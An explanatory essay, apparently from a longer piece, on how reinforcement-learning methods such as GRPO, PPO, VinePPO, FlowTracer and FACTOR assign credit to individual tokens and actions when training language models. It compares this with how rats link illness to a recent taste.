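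A better test would give mice two new flavours before making them ill. If the illness revived the neural patterns for both flavours equally, the interference that Revusky found between tastes would have to arise somewhere else. If it revived the more recent pattern more strongly, the result would match the Sydney experiments, in which a rival taste interfered most when it came shortly before the illness. Zimmerman and colleagues used a delay of only 30 minutes, so recordings with a delay of several hours would also show whether the same mechanism works over the gaps that rats can bridge.

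Zimmerman and colleagues describe the tendency of illness to reactivate the brain's representations of recent flavours as a built-in prior. But they used only adult mice, so the experiments don't show that the tendency is innate. The work on newborn rats is better evidence for that, though it did not include neural recordings.

Researchers also don't know whether primates learn in the same way. Bernstein's ice cream experiments show that people form aversions after one illness, but behaviour alone isn't enough to tell whether nausea revives a flavour's pattern of activity in the amygdala. The best evidence for this mechanism in mice comes from genetically altering hindbrain cells and recording from implanted probes for days, which can't readily be done in healthy volunteers.

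Grove and colleagues did find a human parallel for learning about nutrients. They reanalysed brain scans of 13 men who had drunk a milkshake and found that dopamine release after the drink was concentrated in the left basolateral amygdala, as in mice. Scans of 38 people who drank glucose also showed increased activity on that side. Neither study involved nausea or tested whether the volunteers came to prefer a flavour.

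## Equal credit for every token in a long reasoning trajectory

When a mouse falls ill after a drink, the illness reactivates the neurons that responded to the flavour. The simplest ways of training a language model instead give every token of a trajectory the same signal, a practice called uniform credit.

### The policy-gradient update

Let x be the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on the tokens that the model writes in response. Once the scorer has given the finished response a reward R, the training program changes the model's settings in proportion to

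(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

- p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to token t, given the prompt and the tokens before it.
- ∇ log p is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability. It holds one number for each setting, and adding a small multiple of it to the settings makes the token more probable in that context. Subtracting it makes the token less probable.
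- Σₜ adds up the gradients of all the tokens in the response.
- b is the baseline, the reward that the model earns on average.

R − b is positive if the response scored better than average and negative if it scored worse. Each token has its own gradient, but all of them are multiplied by the same R − b. Ronald Williams published this rule, REINFORCE, in 1992.

Many recent reasoning models are trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25, so every token in a correct attempt gets +0.75 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25. The original version then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes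 these +1.73 and −0.58. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every token gets 0, so the rewards don't change the model.

Because the mean includes each attempt's own reward, the average update is too small by one part in 16 here, before the division. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this bias negligible. When a model works as an agent, acting over several turns and seeing the results of each, the same signal covers all the turns. In the GRPO update that *PBSD* (2026) writes out for this case, a single number multiplies every token of every turn.

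### Why irrelevant tokens get no credit on average

Uniform credit rewards useless tokens when they appear in a good response, but this effect averages out over many responses. The proof takes three steps.

1. Fix the text so far, and let p(a) be the probability that the model writes token a next. The gradient of log p(a) is ∇p(a)/p(a).
2. The average of this gradient over the model's possible choices is Σₐ p(a) × ∇p(a)/p(a) = Σₐ ∇p(a). The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to the gradient of 1, which is zero.
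3. If the token has no influence on the reward, the average of R − b is the same number, c, whichever token the model writes. The average update for that token is c times the average gradient, or c × 0 = 0.

Suppose a model opens its answer with "Okay" 80 per cent of the time and "Right" otherwise, and succeeds equally often after either. Correct answers that open with "Okay" push its probability up, and wrong ones push it down. "Okay" appears four times as often as "Right", but each push is a quarter as large, so its frequency gives it no advantage.

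Steps 1 and 2 also explain why subtracting a baseline b is safe. As long as b doesn't depend on the token in question, its average contribution is zero, so it can reduce noise without changing the expected gradient.

When the choice of token affects the reward, the average update is Σₐ ∇p(a) × Q(a), where Q(a) is the average reward after token a. The update moves probability towards tokens with a higher Q. In his April 2026 survey, Zhang objects that a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. That is true of a single failed trajectory, but over many trajectories the wrong call is followed by failure more often than its alternatives are, which is not the case for the correct actions.

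Credit is "correct" here if it reflects a token's effect on the reward. If a model makes an arithmetic slip and usually repairs it two lines later, the slip barely lowers the expected reward, so even perfect credit would barely discourage it. This may partly explain why *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) found local errors persisting in rewarded responses. The paper also reports that when GRPO training for two small models ran for twice the usual length, accuracy on a set of competition problems levelled off and then fell.

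### One decisive choice among a thousand

Uniform credit is correct in this sense, but it adds variance, meaning random scatter from one sample to the next. For example, a trajectory might consist of 1,000 independent choices, each a coin toss between two tokens. One choice decides the reward, which is 1 if that choice is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the other 999 have no effect. The baseline is 0.5. Each choice has its own parameter, and for a 50/50 choice the gradient of log p with respect to that parameter is +0.5 for one option and −0.5 for the other.

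If the decisive choice is right, its update is (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = +0.25. If it is wrong, the update is (0 − 0.5) × (−0.5), which is also +0.25 because moving away from the wrong option means moving towards the right one. The update for an irrelevant choice multiplies the same reward term, ±0.5, by a gradient unrelated to the reward, so it is +0.25 or −0.25 at random.

If the probabilities are held fixed, the decisive choice moves 0.25N over N trajectories. The random steps for each irrelevant choice partly cancel, so its total movement has a standard deviation of only 0.25√N.

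| Trajectories | Decisive choice | Typical drift of one irrelevant choice | Total squared noise ÷ squared signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 999 |
| 100 | 25 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 999 | 250 | 7.9 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 25 | 0.1 |

The last column compares the combined noise from the 999 irrelevant choices with the signal from the decisive one. The total squared noise is 999 × 0.0625N and the squared signal is 0.0625N², so the two are equal at N = 999. Picking out the decisive choice takes far fewer trajectories, because after 100 it has already moved ten times as far as a typical irrelevant one. But the training program applies the whole update, including the noise.

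Without a baseline, the average update would be the same, but the squared noise from each irrelevant choice would double and the break-even point would rise to 1,999 trajectories.

A rat that has been ill once is in the situation shown in the first row of the table. All 1,000 choices have moved by the same amount, so the data don't show which one was decisive. Engineers can generate the other 998 trajectories, but the rat can't, so it needs some other reason to suspect the drink.

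### Where the example simplifies

A model's choice of token is rarely 50/50. When the model is 99 per cent sure of a token, the gradient is usually close to zero, because the token's probability has little room to increase. By the measure that Li and colleagues use, such a choice between two tokens contributes on average about a twenty-fifth of the squared noise of a 50/50 choice. A thousand of them add about as much noise as 40 choices at 50/50, so the noise depends more on the number of uncertain choices than on the number of tokens. Li and colleagues found that responses of the same length had gradients of widely varying size, and that within a group of attempts at one problem, longer responses tended to have smaller total gradients.

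Tokens also depend on one another, since a choice may matter only if an earlier one went well, and success may need many choices to be right together. *h1* (2025) shows that when a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed, and success is rare, the squared signal-to-noise ratio is roughly proportional to the number of trajectories times the probability of completing the chain. If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a chain of 20 steps succeeds about 1.2 per cent of the time and a chain of 40 about 0.013 per cent. Going from 20 steps to 40 therefore multiplies the number of trajectories needed by nearly 90, whereas doubling the length in the coin-toss example would only double it.

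All the tokens share the model's parameters, so a random push on an irrelevant token can change how the model handles something important elsewhere. This drift is harmless in the example but can do damage in a real model. Sharing parameters also helps, because a lesson that recurs in many contexts gets signal from all of them.

Finally, the usual GRPO formula divides each response's update by its length, so the proof no longer covers every token that has no influence on the reward. If a token makes the response longer without changing its chance of success, the division shrinks that token's updates, and its upward and downward pushes may not cancel.

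### What longer trajectories cost

The survey by Zhang, which he revised in July 2026, gives typical sizes for the tasks that researchers use to train and test models:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
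| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in single-turn reasoning. This estimate uses the same arithmetic and assumptions as the coin-toss example, with turns in place of tokens. Elsewhere in the survey, he says that length alone does not determine a universal multiplier, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the gradients of different actions are related.

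The best measurements come from Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. They define a noise scale, the variance of the update from one trajectory divided by the squared size of the average update. In the coin-toss example this is 999. They measured it for GRPO in two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged figure run, and gave the reward only at the end:

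| Task | Noise scale, 5 actions | Noise scale, 200 actions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 13 | 533 | 41 times |
| Running figure | 144 | 4,032 | 28 times |

The trajectories were 40 times longer, so the noise scale grew roughly in proportion to length. Wei and colleagues had shown mathematically that it should grow no faster than this if the final reward has a fixed range and the average update doesn't shrink as trajectories lengthen. In the chained task of *h1* the average update does shrink, which is why the amount of training needed there rises much more steeply. The noise scale also depended on the task, and at every length it was 4 to 11 times higher for the running figure than for the pendulum. Wei and colleagues used small networks, though, and didn't measure the noise scale in language models.

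For language models, Wei and colleagues compared GRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, a critic, to predict the reward from each intermediate point, so each token can get its own credit. The team varied the batch size, which is the number of trajectories in each update. They trained one model on mathematics, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens, and another on command-line tasks with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens.

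On mathematics tasks, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, but GRPO had caught up or pulled ahead by 1,024. On command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the two methods tied at 2,048. One version of PPO matched GRPO's result with 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At the largest batch size, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 per cent less computing.

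This is what we would expect from the zero-mean proof. Uniform credit is noisy, but the noise averages out over more trajectories. A critic reduces the noise, but when the method relies heavily on the critic's predictions, their errors bias the update, and more sampling doesn't correct that bias. In mathematics, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the two sets of tasks differed in many other ways. The command-line result also comes from a single training run for each method and batch size. The critics had access to information that the model didn't, such as reference answers and the hidden tests that decided the reward, which may explain some of PPO's lead at small batches.

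Noise can also end training. Li and colleagues describe runs in which a model improves for hundreds of steps before its updates suddenly grow and its scores collapse. They replaced GRPO's single baseline with one that changes along the response. The new baseline worked about as well with groups of only 4 attempts as with groups of 32, and it cut the tokens generated by about two thirds. In theory it doesn't change the average credit, so the improvement suggests that noise caused much of the problem.

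The group baseline also has a drawback. With a fixed total number of attempts, making eight at each problem means covering an eighth as many problems. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compared eight attempts per problem with one, using a 7-billion-parameter model, and found that at every training step, an approximate measure of the update's variance was higher with eight.

Evidence from agents is more mixed. Zhang describes an "echo trap", in which agents trained on whole-trajectory credit end up repeating the same action, but he treats it as a failure in one study rather than a general law. *LOGIGEN* (2026) found that giving each turn its own credit helped an 8-billion-parameter model learn faster and reach a higher reward than it did with ordinary GRPO, while a 32-billion-parameter model gained less.

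*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026), a controlled study, found that GRPO improved performance on short planning tasks but helped little on long ones when non-optimal actions outnumbered optimal ones by two to one. The paper attributes this to incorrect credit. Noise or too few successes is a likelier explanation, since the credit is right on average and a group in which every attempt fails produces no update.

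### Resampling from intermediate points

Besides averaging over more whole trajectories, engineers can sample extra continuations from points within a single one. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimates the value of an intermediate point in a response by having the model write several new continuations from there and averaging their rewards. Every token in a reasoning step gets the same credit, which is the value after the step minus the value before it.

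In the coin-toss example, the value is 0.5 until the decisive choice, then jumps to 1 or drops to 0. With exact values, the decisive choice would get +0.5 or −0.5 and the other 999 choices would get zero, so a single trajectory would be enough to find it. The method needs no prior assumption about which kinds of step matter, because it tests each step by generating the rest of the response again.

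The estimates are unbiased with any number of continuations, even one, but noisy when the number is small. Kazemnejad and colleagues used nine by default, and when they compared one, three and nine, accuracy rose with each increase. They also found that most reasoning steps barely changed the model's chance of solving the problem, so uniform credit applies most of its update to steps that made little difference.

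They trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the other methods they tried. Each round of training took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger, but VinePPO still passed PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger. For most of the training, PPO's critic did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

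VinePPO's comparison with GRPO is less conclusive than its comparison with PPO. Every method got 64 scored responses per problem, but that total didn't include VinePPO's extra continuations, and the timed comparison was only against PPO. The results therefore don't show whether GRPO would have matched VinePPO if it had used the same compute to generate more responses.

Extra continuations can easily take more computation than they save. Suppose the 1,000 choices form ten steps of 100. Running nine continuations from the start of each step means generating the equivalent of about 50 extra full trajectories for every trajectory the model learns from. Exact values would confine the credit to one step and cut the squared noise to about a tenth, and nine continuations would reduce it less. Ten times as many ordinary trajectories would cut the squared noise to a tenth with less computation. VinePPO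 makes more sense when good training problems are scarce, because it gets more out of each one. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that, for a given accuracy on the training problems, it did better on new ones.

Resampling also requires returning to the intermediate point. For a written solution, the program only has to feed the partial text back to the model, although Zhang warns that this may not exactly restore the model's internal state. An agent's earlier situation is harder to restore, because a web page may have changed since the agent last loaded it, or a tool that worked the first time may fail the second.

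## Using priors to direct credit in model training

Resampling shows which steps mattered, but it takes a lot of computation. A cheaper method is to guess which tokens mattered and give them more credit. The training program multiplies each token's update by a credit weight, a factor that makes the update for one token larger or smaller than for another:

(R − b) × Σₜ wₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

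If every weight wₜ is 1, this is the ordinary update, and if a token's weight is 0, the model learns nothing from that token. A designer can use the weights to express a prior about which tokens are plausible causes of success or failure.

In the example of 1,000 independent choices, one choice decided the reward, and uniform credit needed 999 trajectories before the signal equalled the noise. Suppose the program credits only 10 of the choices. If the decisive choice is among them, only nine irrelevant choices add noise, and the signal equals the noise after 9 trajectories. But if the program leaves out the decisive choice, the model never learns it, however many trajectories it generates.

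A milder prior could give the 10 candidates a weight of 1 and the other 990 choices a weight of 0.1. The break-even point is the sum of the squared weights of the irrelevant choices, divided by the squared weight of the decisive one. If the decisive choice is a candidate, that is 9 + 990 × 0.01 = 18.9. If it isn't, the break-even point is (10 + 989 × 0.01) / 0.01 = 1,989.

| Weights | Break-even if the decisive choice is a candidate | Break-even if it is not |
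|---|---|---|
| 1 for every choice | 999 | 999 |
| 1 for the 10 candidates, 0 for the rest | 9 | Never |
| 1 for the 10 candidates, 0.1 for the rest | 19 | 1,989 |

With the milder prior, a wrong guess only slows learning. A wrong guess with a weight of zero prevents it, just as no amount of evidence can raise the probability of flu in the Bayesian example if flu is left off the list of causes.

### Later actions matter more

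The oldest of these priors is recency. Engineers express it by discounting, which multiplies the reward by a number γ, slightly below 1, for every step between an action and the outcome. This is the assumption that learning theorists made about animals before 1966. A common version, Generalized Advantage Estimation, combines discounting with a critic:

Âₜ = Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ δₜ₊ₖ, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

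V(s) is the critic's prediction of the reward from situation s, and δ is the temporal-difference error. The credit Âₜ for an action adds up the errors from that step onwards, and each error counts for less the later it comes. The designer sets γ and λ by hand. If both are 1, the credit is the final reward minus V(sₜ), with no preference for recent actions.

Recency is a poor guide when the decisive choice comes early. In the 1,000-choice example, suppose each choice's weight is multiplied by 0.99 for every step between it and the end. The break-even point is 49 trajectories if the decisive choice is the last one, but about 1.2 million if it comes 500 steps before the end. Discounting beats uniform credit only if the decisive choice is among roughly the last 150.

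There is little direct evidence that recency itself helps language models. Zhang describes AgentPRM, which uses this kind of estimate to score an agent's turns and reportedly needs about an eighth as many samples as a method that scores turns by sampling continuations. Because AgentPRM combines a learned critic with discounting, this result doesn't isolate the effect of discounting.

### Uncertain or surprising tokens matter more

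Another prior holds that a token matters more if the model could easily have written something else. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured this with entropy:

Hₜ = −Σⱼ pₜ,ⱼ log pₜ,ⱼ

Here pₜ,ⱼ is the probability of the jth possible token at position t. Entropy is zero when one token has a probability of 1, and 0.693 when two tokens each have a probability of 0.5. In about a million tokens that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote while solving competition problems, just over half had an entropy below 0.01, and 20 per cent had an entropy above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "thus", which introduce a new turn in the reasoning. Low-entropy tokens often finished a word or a mathematical expression.

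Wang and colleagues trained models on only the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy and compared the results with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that used every token. On two years of a mathematics competition, their method about matched DAPO with an 8-billion-parameter model, led by 5 points with a 14-billion-parameter model, and led by 8 and 11 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. Training on 10 or 50 per cent of the tokens worked less well.

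Training only on the other 80 per cent gave much worse results, but those tokens could still be important. The model learns little from near-certain tokens, whatever their importance, because their gradients are close to zero. Masking them therefore removes little noise, so most of any benefit must come from masking the 30 per cent or so with intermediate entropy. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the 20 per cent with the highest entropy also keeps the model exploring different solutions.

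*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses surprise to choose between two estimates of credit for an agent. Episode credit compares the outcome of the whole trajectory with other attempts at the same task. Step credit compares attempts that reached the same observation, which is more specific but noisier. The method, called GACA, computes how improbable each response was, averaged over its tokens, and divides by the average for the trajectory to get a score c. It then mixes the two estimates:

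λ = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1), and credit = (1 − λ) × episode credit + λ × step credit

A response of average surprise (c = 1) gets 75 per cent of its credit from the step estimate, and a response twice as surprising gets all of its credit from that estimate. The designers chose the formula by hand, but the surprise comes from the model.

The experiments used ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

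| How the two estimates were mixed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Episode credit only | 85.9% |
| Step credit only | 84.6% |
| Best fixed mixture | 93.1% |
| Mixture guided by surprise (GACA) | 96.9% |
| Same weights, shuffled among the steps | 88.5% |

Most of the gain over either estimate alone comes from mixing them. The surprise score adds 3.8 points, or about five of the 128 test tasks. The table reports the best checkpoint of a single trained model per method, so a gap of that size could partly reflect chance. The shuffled weights did worse than any of the fixed mixtures near their average, which suggests that uneven weights in the wrong places can be worse than uniform ones.

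In CARL, another method Zhang describes, agents learn only from their high-entropy actions. It performed as well as training on every action, with 72 per cent fewer updates.

### Tokens that feed the answer matter more

A language model's attention scores indicate how strongly each new token draws on each earlier one. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, use these scores to trace which tokens pass information from the question to the answer. Their method, FlowTracer, has four steps:

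1. Treat the attention that token k pays to an earlier token i as the strength Wᵢₖ of a link from i to k, averaged over the middle layers of the model.
2. Working back from the answer, compute how much of each token's influence reaches it: h(i) = Σₖ Wᵢₖ h(k), with h = 1 for the answer's own tokens.
3. Rescale each link to W′ᵢₖ = Wᵢₖ h(k) / h(i), so that links leading nowhere disappear and the links leaving each token add up to 1.
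4. Send one unit of flow from the question along the rescaled links and record how much passes through each token.

Suppose a token has a link of 0.2 to a line that leads to the answer (h = 0.5) and a link of 0.6 to a line that the model later abandons (h = 0). The token's h is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.1. After rescaling, the useful link has a strength of 0.1 / 0.1 = 1 and the other has a strength of 0, although the attention weight from the abandoned line was three times as large.

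FlowTracer then gives a weight of 1.5 to the 40 per cent of tokens with the most flow, and a weight of 1 to the rest. To test whether these high-flow tokens affect the answer, Dong and colleagues blocked attention to 20 per cent of the tokens in solutions to school arithmetic problems. Blocking the highest-flow tokens changed 46 per cent of the answers, compared with 30 per cent for random tokens and 15 per cent for the lowest-flow ones.

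They then trained models with different rules for choosing the tokens that got extra credit. The figures are average accuracy, in per cent, on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Tokens with extra credit | 4B model, 1K tokens | 4B model, 8K tokens | 8B model, 1K tokens | 8B model, 8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 37.1 | 44.8 | 39.4 | 50.3 |
| Random | 37.2 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 50.9 |
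| High entropy | 37.3 | 44.5 | 40.5 | 49.2 |
| High flow | 39.4 | 48.6 | 43.4 | 52.5 |

Giving high-entropy tokens more weight brought little or no advantage here. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who masked the other tokens instead and also found no clear gain with their 8-billion-parameter model.

The source of FlowTracer's gain is less intuitive, because high-flow tokens are often punctuation marks and line breaks, which are odd things to blame for a wrong answer. Giving extra credit only to such structural tokens brought the 4B model to 38.8 per cent, three quarters of the way from GRPO to the full method, while giving it only to content words brought it to 37.6. The model may gather information about a finished line at the punctuation mark, which would make that mark important to the calculation.

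### An action's credit comes first, then its tokens' shares

An agent's action, such as a click or a command, usually takes several tokens. *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun et al., 2026) presents FACTOR, a method that first sets the credit for the whole action and then divides it among the tokens. FACTOR assumes that the action is the right unit for judging success.

An action's credit is its reward plus the change in predicted reward, r + V(after) − V(before). To train the predictor V, FACTOR resets the simulated environment to two intermediate points in a trajectory and samples four short continuations from each. The actions' credits add up to the trajectory's total credit even when the predictor is wrong, because each intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once.

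To divide an action's credit among its tokens, FACTOR uses a copy of the model that is shown what happened after the action. A token of a helpful action gets more of the credit if seeing the result makes it more probable, and a token of a harmful action gets more of the blame if seeing the result makes it less probable. Each token's credit is the action's credit times a multiplier, and FACTOR scales the multipliers so that they average 1. For example, if an action has a credit of +0.6 and its three tokens have multipliers of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, the tokens get +0.9, +0.45 and +0.45, which still average +0.6. In SERL, an earlier method without this constraint, the division changed the average credit of 28 per cent of actions by more than a tenth.

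Ma and colleagues compared FACTOR with their own reproduction of SERL, using a 7-billion-parameter model and three training runs per method. FACTOR's success rate was 2.2 points higher on ALFWorld, 2.4 on a simulated web shop and 4.2 on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. FACTOR scored higher in all nine pairs of runs.

When they removed separate credit for each action, the success rate fell by 2.1, 1.9 and 3.5 points on the three benchmarks. Dividing credit equally among an action's tokens made almost no difference on ALFWorld and lowered the success rate by 1.6 and 2.1 points on the other two. More of the gain therefore came from measuring what each action achieved than from a prior about tokens. That measurement needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as SERL, and 25 per cent more time. Giving SERL the same amount of computing closed only a small part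 of the gap.

### A judge or a fixed category decides

A language model can also read a trajectory and score its steps, and Zhang describes several ways to do this. In CAPO, the model being trained critiques each of its own reasoning steps, and the training program turns the critiques into scores. In CriticSearch, a separate judge scores each turn of a search agent. The judge sees the correct answer and does not change during training. TARL uses a judge to score the turns of an agent that uses tools, and its paper reports a gain of over 6 per cent in pass rate. The methods were tested on different tasks and against different baselines, so their results don't show which kind of judge works best.

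Other methods sort tokens or actions into categories. HICRA gives more credit to planning than to routine steps, and TRIAGE bases an action's credit on its role. QLLM has a language model write a short program that assigns credit among cooperating agents, and the training code applies that program to every trajectory. This prior comes from a model, but it stays fixed and an engineer can read it.

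### When weights are safe

The proof that irrelevant tokens get no credit on average needs the same weight for every token the model might write at that point. If the text before a token fixes its weight w, the average update for an irrelevant token is

w × c × Σₐ ∇p(a) = w × c × 0 = 0

As before, c is the average of R − b, which is the same whichever irrelevant token the model samples. If the weight depends on the sampled token, the average update is c × Σₐ w(a)∇p(a). This sum is generally not zero, even though the unweighted gradients ∇p(a) add up to zero.

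Suppose the model writes "so" 80 per cent of the time and "thus" otherwise, and the choice has no effect on the answer. The gradient of log p with respect to one parameter that favours "so" is +0.2 for "so" and −0.8 for "thus". Now let the rarer word have twice the weight:

| Word | Probability × gradient | Weight | Weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.8 × 0.2 = +0.16 | 1 | +0.16 |
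| "thus" | 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16 | 2 | −0.32 |
| Total | 0 | | −0.16 |

If the response has started well, with a 0.75 chance of success when the average is 0.5, c is +0.25 and the average update is −0.04. The model drifts towards "thus" for no reason. After a bad start, c is negative and the model drifts towards "so". If the baseline equalled the expected reward at each point, c would be zero and the drift would disappear, but GRPO uses one baseline for the whole response.

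Weights that depend on later text can cause the same problem. The general condition for avoiding it is that the average of w × (R − b) must be the same whichever token the model writes. An irrelevant choice of token can break this condition if it changes the token's weight, for instance because the model attends more to a line break than to a comma when it processes later text.

| Prior | Fixed by hand | Read from the model | What the weight depends on |
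|---|---|---|---|
| Recency | γ and λ | Nothing, apart from any critic | Distance from the end, and so the length of later text |
| High entropy | The 20% cut-off | Entropy | Earlier text, except for the cut-off |
| GACA | The mixing formula | Surprise | The sampled response and the rest of the trajectory |
| FlowTracer | The 40% cut-off and the weight of 1.5 | Attention | The sampled token, later text and the answer |
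| FACTOR's token shares | Multipliers that average 1 | Change in probability with hindsight | The sampled tokens and the result of the action |
| A judge | The instructions | The judge's opinion | Usually the whole trajectory |

Entropy comes closest to meeting the condition, but its cut-off comes from ranking tokens against one another, so each token's weight depends slightly on the others. FACTOR requires its multipliers to average 1, which preserves the action's total credit but not each token's credit.

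When the condition is met, the weighted update still pushes a token that matters in the right direction, but by more or less than the ordinary update would. If each situation had its own parameters, positive weights would change only the speed of learning, but situations share parameters, so a large weight on one lesson can override another.

### Reward shaping

Instead of weighting the updates, a designer can add small rewards along the way. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a particular form of added reward leaves the best policy (the best way of acting) unchanged. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that says how promising each situation looks, and adds a bonus at every step:

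F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here, s is the situation before the step and s′ is the situation after it. When γ is 1, the bonuses over a trajectory add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). If Φ is 0 at the end, every response to the same prompt gets the same total bonus, −Φ(start), so the bonuses can't change which response is best.

For example, suppose a response's potential is 0.5 at the start, rises to 0.9 after a promising line and drops to 0 at the end. The bonuses are +0.4 and −0.9, for a total of −0.5. If the potential instead falls to 0.1 in the middle, the bonuses are −0.4 and −0.1, and the total is still −0.5. By contrast, a plain bonus of 0.1 for every line that checks the work can add up without limit, so twenty checking lines would earn 2, more than a correct answer worth 1.

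This guarantee limits how much the prior can help. If each action gets credit for all the shaped rewards that follow it, its credit is R − Φ(s), so the potential acts only as a baseline. In the 1,000-choice example, suppose the decisive choice comes in the middle and Φ is exactly right. Every choice after it gets zero credit, but every choice before it still gets +0.5 or −0.5, so the noise falls by only half.

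FACTOR gives each action only its own bonus, using the predictor V as the potential. Exact predictions would remove all the noise in the example, but errors in V misdirect credit even though the total is right. Ma and colleagues found that the sign of an action's credit matched that of a more careful estimate 84 per cent of the time.

### How close this comes to taste aversion

The comparison between these methods and a rat's learning is an analogy. The methods' developers justify the weights by entropy, attention and predicted reward, not by animal learning. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024), a study of evolved neural networks, comes closer, because it cites Garcia's experiments as examples of learning that uses information other than reward. *Type theory in human-like learning and inference* (2022) treats the rat's bias as a structural limit on which associations an animal will make. It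 also claims that the aversion forms however long the delay, which the delay experiments contradict. Neither paper applies the idea to credit in language-model training.

The analogy is weakened by the fact that a rat's prior depends on the outcome. The rat blames tastes for illness, and lights and sounds for pain. Entropy and recency rank the tokens in the same order whatever went wrong, and Garcia and Koelling's crossed result ruled out a single ranking of this kind for the rat's cues. The token ranking stays the same partly because an outcome reward is a single number, and a score of 0 could mean that the program crashed, ran too slowly or gave the wrong result.

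A closer counterpart would use the kind of failure to assign blame. An error message about a missing file would put the blame on the tokens that named the file, and a wrong total would put it on the tokens that did the arithmetic. FACTOR's hindsight copy and some of the judges can do something like this, because their input includes what happened after the action. But such weights depend on later text, so they lose the protection that entropy-based weights nearly have.

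The case for building priors into training has four premises:

1. In the tasks a model trains on, some kinds of token are regularly more likely than others to decide the outcome.
2. Designers or a pretrained model can say which kinds those are.
3. The weights save more samples than their mistakes cost.
4. The model does not learn to exploit the weights.

### Regularities in what decides the outcome

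Some of the patterns last through training. After Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model, 87 per cent of the positions with the highest entropy were the same as before. High-flow tokens also appeared at regular intervals, near the ends of clauses.

These regularities show where the model is uncertain or gathers information, which may not be where it decides the outcome. For example, a model can be uncertain whether to write "so" or "thus" when the choice doesn't affect the outcome. GACA's surprise score has the same limitation. In a test of 64 decisions, the agent's actions varied more where the score was high, but the test didn't measure whether the different actions led to different outcomes.

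Zhang argues that an agent's decisive steps are rare and often impossible to recognise in advance. The best prior also varies by task. FACTOR's token shares, for example, helped in two environments but not in the third. The rat has an easier problem because poisons enter through the mouth wherever it lives, whereas a model may train on arithmetic, web browsing and programming in the same week.

This premise probably holds within a narrow family of tasks. Nothing here shows that one rule about tokens holds for all of them.

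### Who can state the regularities

Designers can set a rule by hand, but the rules that work are sensitive to small changes. When Dong and colleagues raised the weight on high-flow tokens from 1.5 to 2, the 4B model's accuracy fell from 39.4 to 33.3 per cent, below the 37.1 per cent it reached with ordinary GRPO. Using the flow values directly as weights gave 28.7 per cent, so flow was useful for ranking tokens but a poor measure of how much credit each one deserved.

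A pretrained model may contain more knowledge than its designers can write down. Its training text includes many accounts of why programs fail and proofs go wrong, and a model used as a judge can apply that knowledge to a new kind of task. Its judgments can also be biased, and Zhang warns that a model scoring its own steps may overrate them.

A judge also can't answer some questions about credit, however carefully it reads the log. Suppose an agent always succeeds, and chooses tool A or tool B according to some feature of the environment that the log doesn't record. Perhaps A would always work and B works only when the agent chose it, or perhaps the reverse is true. The logs would be identical in both cases, so they can't show which tool is better. Zhang uses an example of this form to prove that text alone may not reveal even whether an action deserves credit or blame. The judge would have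 to rely on what it already believes about the tools, whereas restoring the environment and trying the other tool would show which case is true.

The true cause of a failure may also lie outside the trajectory, just as flu, rather than the sauce, probably made Seligman sick. If a task fails because a website is down, a weighting rule that only divides blame among tokens will still penalize some of them. The rule moves the blame without making it more accurate, much as the scapegoat sweets given to cancer patients draw the aversion away from other foods.

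### Samples saved and bias added

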